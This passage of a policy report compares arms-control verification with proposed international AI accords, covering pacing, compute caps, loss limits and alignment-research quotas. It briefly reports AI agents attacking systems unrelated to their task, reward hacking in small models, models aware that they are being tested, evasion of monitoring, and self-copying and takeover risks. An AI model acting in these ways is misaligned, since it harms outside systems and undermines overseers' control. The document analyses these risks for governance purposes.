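| Missiles and bombers | 1,600 | No limit | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
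| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,700–2,200 | 1,550 |
| How warheads on missiles counted | A fixed number for each type of missile | Each side used its own definition | The actual number on each missile |
| Short-notice inspections per year | 28 | None | 18 |

Under START, the parties estimated warheads by counting launchers, assuming that each one held a missile, and multiplying by a number assigned to that type of missile, usually the most warheads it had ever carried in a test. This estimate was easy to check but could be far from the real number. The United States converted four submarines to carry non-nuclear cruise missiles, yet each still counted as if it had 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 nonexistent warheads to the American total. The rules for bombers undercounted instead, so an American bomber with room for 20 nuclear cruise missiles counted as only ten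 warheads.

Missiles on trucks and trains were harder to track than missiles in silos. The United States first proposed banning mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union refused. As a compromise, START capped the warheads on mobile ICBMs at 1,100, and each side recorded the missiles' serial numbers, announced their movements and let inspectors watch the assembly plants. After 15 years, the United States knew the Russian mobile force well enough to agree to end the monitoring at the plants under New START.

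The Moscow Treaty had no verification measures. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading it, because it contained only reductions that both had already announced. The treaty also had no agreed definition of a deployed warhead, so even perfect intelligence could not have shown whether a party was complying.

New START restored the inspections and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Ten times a year, a team could visit a base, hear how many warheads each missile there carried, and choose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads, provided the inspectors could still count them. Up to eight more inspections a year covered stored or converted weapons. In the treaty's first year, each country used all 18 inspections, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces, according to Air & Space Forces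 Magazine's *New START*.

Could ten spot checks police hundreds of missiles? Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts three extra warheads on 50 of them, for a gain of 150. If every check picks a missile at random, the chance that ten checks find at least one violation is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

If the country overloads only five missiles, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But it then gains just 15 warheads, about 1 percent of the treaty limit, and takes a risk every year for an advantage that would hardly matter in a war.

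American officials judged treaties in much the same way. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A CIA paper on SALT II defined verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter such a violation. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations and called its standard "effective verification", although the Congressional Research Service found little difference between the two standards in practice.

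Significant violations are easier to detect when arsenals are large. *Verifying START* argues that because both sides would keep so many weapons, only large-scale cheating would matter, and it would be easy to detect. The IAEA's task is harder, because for a country with no nuclear weapons, acquiring enough plutonium for a single bomb is a significant violation. Deeper cuts by the nuclear powers would make their own treaties harder to verify too, because smaller violations would matter.

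### The end of New START

Both parties met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data. It still promised to keep to the numerical limits.

American agencies then had to judge Russian compliance from the outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that they concluded Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The limits had therefore held, at least roughly, without inspectors. Each side still knew the other's forces well from national technical means and years of earlier inspections, though that knowledge becomes less reliable with age.

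New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, without verification. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

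The Trump administration wanted a broader treaty because New START did not cover China's growing arsenal or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States. China refused to join, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its ICBMs, though this would take considerable time and money, and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months. The United States could also load hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers within days or weeks. By the same estimates, Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If both countries did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation considers that highly unlikely, but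 expects each government to plan for the worst now that it knows less about the other.

By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." In their statement, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention limits (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

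### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. They may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The convention's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modeled it on the IAEA.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declaration and then verify the destruction. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile, completing the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that all members had declared. No nuclear treaty has achieved as much, though this total excludes any weapons that members never declared.

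Civilian industry is harder to control than old stockpiles because some chemicals used as weapons also have peaceful uses. Manufacturers now make plastics with phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, with the tightest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities must report it, and many of their plants are open to routine inspection. Members also get help with the peaceful uses of chemistry, which gives countries without chemical weapons a reason to accept the reporting and inspections.

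The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, a procedure Wasil and colleagues describe in their comparison of five security agreements. Any member can request an inspection of another, which cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, an accused state needs only one friendly permanent member to block action.

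No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that an accuser must act on its intelligence in public and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

Inspectors could establish that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the penalties were too weak to stop it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, continued to use chemical weapons under Bashar al-Assad, and failed to comply with OPCW investigations. Members suspended its rights in the OPCW in April 2021. Anything more forceful had to go through the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Assad.

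Accusations against a great power led to even less action. The United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. As of 2024, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and had not opened an official inspection.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, the same year as the first SALT agreements, and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 187 parties, but no inspectors and no formal way to verify compliance. Since 1987, parties have been expected to file annual reports on topics such as their laboratories, defensive research and unusual disease outbreaks. A support unit with three full-time staff handles the paperwork.

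The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it almost from the start. Its secret program, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. They produced huge quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The outside world learned the extent of the program from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Satellites were of limited use because a plant that grows deadly bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines.

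Governments later tried to add verification measures to the Biological Weapons Convention. A group of experts began studying the options in 1991, and years of negotiation produced a draft protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the measures would still let a cheater hide significant work in facilities that it did not have to declare. American officials also worried that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. Inspections thorough enough to find the hidden work would have put those secrets at greater risk.

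Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for the failure to detect Biopreparat, and a program of that size would have been hard to hide from on-site inspectors. But the Soviet government was refusing on-site nuclear inspections in 1972 and would probably have refused biological ones too, so the practical alternative at the time may have been no convention.

### Which conditions went with agreement

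Wasil and colleagues conclude from their five cases that verification is essential. Besides the IAEA and the treaties above, they include the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group founded in 1996 whose members coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology. It makes every decision by consensus, so Russia has been able to obstruct updates to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine, and the other members cannot expel it. The contrast between the chemical and biological weapons treaties best supports their conclusion, because both ban a whole class of weapons that civilian industry could help to make. With so few agreements, however, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of verification from the other differences among them. The same caution applies to the other conditions that seem to have helped the successful treaties.

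Silos, missiles and bombers could be counted because they are large and few, and both sides could agree on what one was. Chemical weapons are harder to count because a nerve agent has no natural unit and its ingredients pass through ordinary factories. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention made up for this by letting inspectors into those factories. Fujimoto and Benz offer a broader condition, which is that verification has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Missiles and chemical samples meet this condition equally well.

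Rivals were also roughly equal when they agreed to limits. Fujimoto and Benz write that American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to lock in a nuclear lead, and that arms control began after the gap had narrowed. China's position today fits this pattern. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. The INF Treaty is an exception, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, though both ended with none of the missiles the treaty covered. Whether an agreement leaves rivals equal may therefore matter more than whether they were equal beforehand, and a state that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it there.

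Another condition is that the parties gave up little of military value. The Moscow Treaty recorded cuts that both sides had already planned, and critics of New START argued that Russia's aging force would shrink with or without it. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before the convention. When a treaty only ratifies decisions that states have made for other reasons, its main benefit is the information gained from any inspections. The INF Treaty is again the exception, because it required both sides to destroy modern missiles that they had recently deployed at great expense. Biopreparat is a warning, because the Soviet Union took the opportunity to build germ weapons after the United States had decided they were not worth having.

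Mutual fear gave the superpowers a motive for agreements. Neither could expect to survive a nuclear war, so each gained from making one less likely, even if the other gained too. But both were already afraid in the 1950s, and agreements became common only after satellites let each side check on the other. More recently, three leaders affirmed the shared danger in the Shenzhen declaration but agreed to no limits.

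The Federation of American Scientists adds that arms control must be kept separate from other disputes, a condition that has become harder to meet. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Both now say that talks depend on better relations overall. Cold War governments did not always keep arms control separate either, as the fate of SALT II shows. But Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

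## What an AI accord would prohibit or slow

Negotiators of an AI accord would first have to choose what to limit. Proposals range from banning a few uses of AI that almost nobody defends to stopping everyone from training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

### Four levels of agreement

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but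 that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay ranks four kinds of international agreement by difficulty. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report, describe them, starting with the easiest:

1. a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons;
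2. testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. "full pacing" or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

This order fits the record of arms control, in which rivals have mostly given up things of little military value. A government loses almost nothing by agreeing that chatbots should not help people make germ weapons. Amodei argues that even a speed limit would mean giving up little strategic advantage, because progress would slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison is loose, because those treaties capped a stock of objects that satellites could photograph, while a speed limit would cap a rate of improvement, most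 of which happens inside companies.

### Narrow bans and shared testing

The best-known proposal for narrow bans came a year earlier. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organizers' suggestions included bans on giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval.

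Some of these red lines restrict people and others restrict the AI itself. A government can obey a ban on mass surveillance by choosing not to carry it out. Such a ban resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. But a developer may want to prevent a model from copying itself and still fail, because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. A red line against self-copying is therefore only as effective as the tests that show whether a model is likely to cross it, which leads to Amodei's second level.

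Testing before release also leaves a gap, because companies use their best models internally first. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, gives scores for released and unreleased Claude models on a scale that combines many benchmarks. The best released model scored 179.4, while one that Anthropic used only internally scored 186.3. An accord that required testing just before release would have missed the stronger model, even though models used inside AI companies are the ones that can speed up AI research.

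Amodei's November sequel proposes principles for American legislation that would close this gap. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, it proposes requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. An international testing agreement would need a similar rule, which would be far more intrusive than a check on finished products because foreign or international testers would examine models that a company had not yet shown to anyone.

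### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period. A company that finishes a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

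Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect with the group's model of AI progress. The median results were modest.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays are short partly because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait and lose only the advantage the new one would have given them. A rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would also encourage companies to improve their models in steps too small to count.

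Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait Anthropic offers inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

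This dispute stems from a disagreement about how much time alignment research needs. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown would have to be international. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two agree that one developer cannot do much by stopping alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

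### The most detailed draft of a halt

Proposals for the fourth level usually limit compute. The draft treaty Miotti published in 2023 centers on a global compute cap, which would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed successor. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Under its plan, the United States and China would head a coalition of countries that limits both the size of training runs and research into making them more efficient.

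The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and the coalition monitors them. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring.

Existing models could stay in use, but the upper limit on training compute is low enough that developers could not legally train some of them again. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low.

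To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, 16 chips would need roughly 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore carry out a medium-sized run without approval, but a run large enough to be prohibited would take too long to be practical.

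Limits on training would not be enough, because developers could still get better models out of the same compute. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general-purpose AI toward superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues propose this reluctantly, writing that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." They expect the ban to be enforceable because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, such as those on a published list, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

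Much would stay legal, including using today's AI and developing systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars. The boundary between permitted and prohibited work may be hard to draw, because a technique that makes a specialized model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and there is a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also demand progress on misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades.

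They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. Their plan starts with confidence-building and transparency measures, and adds restrictions as political support grows. The superpowers followed a similar path, agreeing in 1972 to limits on launchers that satellites could check, and 15 years later to inspectors at missile factories. Going slowly is risky because the number of chips in the world keeps growing, and governments may build secret data centers in the meantime. If a company trained a dangerous model before the limits took effect, the coalition would also have to control how people ran it, which would take much more invasive inspections.

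Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because a group of one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They also concede that a country that openly quit the agreement might have a short breakout time, because chips would remain in monitored data centers. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

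Whether the agreement is worth its drawbacks depends heavily on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it, and note that many experts put the chance at about that level. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a few years of careful work would remove most of it, has good reason to prefer a limit on the pace of AI development.

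### How a fixed cap erodes

A compute cap limits the computing power used to develop AI, but the danger comes from AI's capabilities. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimates a factor of about six. Over two years, the requirement would fall by a factor of nine at the first rate and about 36 at the second.

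| Years after the cap takes effect | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth at 3× a year | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth at 6× a year | Cap that would hold capability constant at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.16 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The middle columns show how much compute a developer would have needed at signing to get the same result. At the sixfold rate, a legal training run three years later achieves what would have taken 216 times as much compute at signing.

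Something similar happened to the SALT agreements, which capped missile launchers while both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. Nuclear safeguards have less of this problem because the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, 8 kg, does not shrink by a factor of six each year.

The parties could keep lowering the cap, but to offset a sixfold annual gain they would have to halve it about every four and a half months. No arms-control treaty has worked at that speed, and amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the consent of all five of its nuclear-weapon states. The MIRI draft makes changes easier by giving power over the agreement to a small council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China. Negotiators could also write a schedule into the treaty that lowered the cap automatically unless the parties agreed to stop it. But they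 would have to choose the rate in advance, and progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like that could make a schedule obsolete with little warning.

Even if the cap fell on time, small groups of chips would eventually be able to exceed it. At the sixfold rate, the cap would drop below the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP after about two years and seven months. By the end of the third year, the 16 chips that anyone may own could complete a run at the lowered cap in about eight days. The coalition would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

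Lowering the cap therefore helps for a while, but the agreement can last for decades only if algorithms improve more slowly. This makes the research ban the most important part of the draft, and it is also the most controversial. If the ban reduced the annual gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, then after three years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve only what about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could at the start, and the council could keep up by lowering the cap once a year.

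### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed how far this erosion had gone. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of its founders, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used far less. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

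California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP in their AI laws to define the frontier models that must meet safety requirements. An accord with the same threshold would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ in such rules, but with sixfold gains each year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably still have blocked most of these models, although "far less" is too vague to be sure. At the sixfold rate, however, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years. An accord that took that long to negotiate could therefore start with a cap that allowed models as capable as some from 2026.

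Anthropic's disclosure also makes secret projects look easier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most accords that depend on tracking compute. One of them is Plan A, proposed by the AI Futures Project. It would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters can exploit them too, publication helps anyone breaking the accord. A ban on research avoids this problem, but a country that secretly broke the ban could gain a lead without others knowing.

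Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest and most capable ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks the effect on accords depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows.

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, producing artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on single training runs would miss most of the experiments because each is small, but a limit on a company's total research compute would include them.

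In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to reduce the share of their compute that goes to capabilities research. Companies would report how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the reports. In their example, the capabilities share drops from 64 percent to 19 percent, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement, by a year, which is much longer than Lifland's estimate for a waiting period. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement such as MIRI's.

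A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would let companies keep their data centers and revenue, which makes it easier to accept than a halt. But total compute keeps growing, and if a company's tripled, 15 percent of it would equal 45 percent of the earlier total. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and a company could describe the same experiment as safety work.

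### Limiting capability directly

If compute is a poor stand-in for capability, an accord could try to limit capability itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting text during the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model.

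A limit on loss is attractive because loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and developers can measure it early. Loss also keeps its meaning when algorithms improve, so the limit would not erode as a compute cap does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. 机器之心 gives the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, was more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's combined scale against GPT-4.5's 137.

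Developers could also make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing the last steps of pretraining. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a cruder trick, which is to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with the limit. They still think a loss limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development.

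Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Errors in the reward setup can then teach a model to chase high scores by any means. Anthropic's automated tests of four models trained in the same period found the most misaligned behavior in the smallest (a score of 3.19) and the least in the largest (2.67). Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. More pretraining also carries a risk, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

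Anthropic would therefore combine several measurements, including scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan argues that finished models are harder to disguise, because to do so a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This is a good argument for companies that compete for customers, but it is weaker for an accord between states, since a secret military project has no customers and its government could easily hide its best results.

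Timing is a more basic problem for capability limits. No one can score a finished model until it exists, but Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. A capability limit can slow or stop development if models improve in small steps and developers test each one, but it offers little protection against a sudden jump in capability.

### Limiting research and electricity

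A ban on research targets the cause of the erosion, but research is harder to observe than a large training run. Biological weapons pose the same difficulty, but AI research requires even less equipment than work in a germ laboratory, and much of it is writing code. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The 2025 argument that the experts are few enough to keep track of has since become weaker. AI systems now do a growing part of AI research, and a government cannot interview them as it would human experts or count on them to blow the whistle. A small team with a good model might do work that once took a large laboratory. But these systems run on chips, so monitoring data centers would help enforce the research ban as well as the cap on training.

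Electricity, by contrast, is easy to measure. Huamani and Chan quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who suggests that governments could slow AI by limiting data centers' access to electricity and water. Large data centers, like missile silos, do not move, and they need power lines and cooling equipment that are difficult to hide.

However, an electricity meter cannot show whether power is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so a power limit strict enough to slow research would also reduce the supply of ordinary AI services. More efficient chips would weaken the limit over time, just as better algorithms weaken a compute cap.

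Electricity use also reveals large projects much better than small ones. Suppose a developer spreads a training run over 100 days and each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts, which a power company would certainly notice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows, needs about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 300 American homes. A government could hide that load in almost any factory or office building.

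## How an accord could require alignment research

Most arms treaties work by prohibition, and the MIRI draft likewise bans research that would make AI more capable. An accord could also require its members to do or fund alignment research. A slowdown helps only if someone uses the extra time, and neither a compute cap nor a waiting period guarantees that. Amodei warns that pacing must not become "an empty exercise".

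Treaties rarely require research, but environmental law offers a precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to cooperate in studying the ozone layer, two years before the Montreal Protocol limited any of the chemicals that damage it. The convention set no amount of research that each state had to do.

### Why companies do too little

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that the safety of AI systems is a public good, so each developer is tempted to leave safety work to others.

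Suppose that solving a particular alignment problem costs $100 million and would save each of ten developers $30 million in expected losses from accidents. Together they would save $300 million, but a developer that paid alone would lose $70 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead. But each would do better still if the other nine paid without it. The developers also have little reason to count the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

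This argument applies to some kinds of safety more than others. According to the law paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), competition already pushes companies to fix frequent failures such as invented facts, because customers prefer reliable products. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. The paper cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased AI as an example of a safety problem, which suggests respondents thought catastrophic risks were especially neglected. The survey measured opinion, not what companies spend.

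*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a model of one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. In this model, the pursuit of profit can lead both the provider and its customers to invest in safety, and a legal minimum raises that investment further. The result probably does not extend to disasters that no customer has experienced.

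In his November essay, Amodei writes that companies also compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. But in the same essay, Amodei calls the commercial pressure to cut corners "very real".

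An accord could add to these incentives in four main ways.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who sees the results | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required share of compute or spending | Each developer | The developer, unless it must publish | Relabel other work as alignment research |
| Proof of safety before training or release | Each developer | The examiners | Train the model to pass the test |
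| Joint laboratory | Member states | All members | Withhold the best models and researchers |
| Pooled testing by national institutes | Governments | The institutes, and the public in part | Withhold the newest model |

### A required share of compute or spending

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called on AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. By one estimate, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development that year, so a third would have been about $1.7 billion.

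OpenAI set itself a quota for alignment research in July 2023, when it promised a new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. No outsider had the right to check whether the company kept this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

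A treaty could create that right, but inspectors would still have to decide what counts as alignment research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. The software would not help much here, because alignment training and capabilities training differ in purpose but use the same chips for the same kinds of calculation.

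A company could easily meet a spending quota by relabelling existing research as safety work, without doing any new research. For example, a company with a $5 billion research budget might spend $250 million on alignment and $750 million on making its products more reliable. If an accord required it to spend 20 percent of its research budget on safety, it could count both and report exactly $1 billion.

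Negotiators could count only work on a published list of problems, such as detecting deception by a model, toward the requirement. A narrow list is easier to audit, but it may exclude ideas that turn out to matter. Negotiators could also require companies to publish their results, which would spread the benefits and let outside experts judge whether the work was real.

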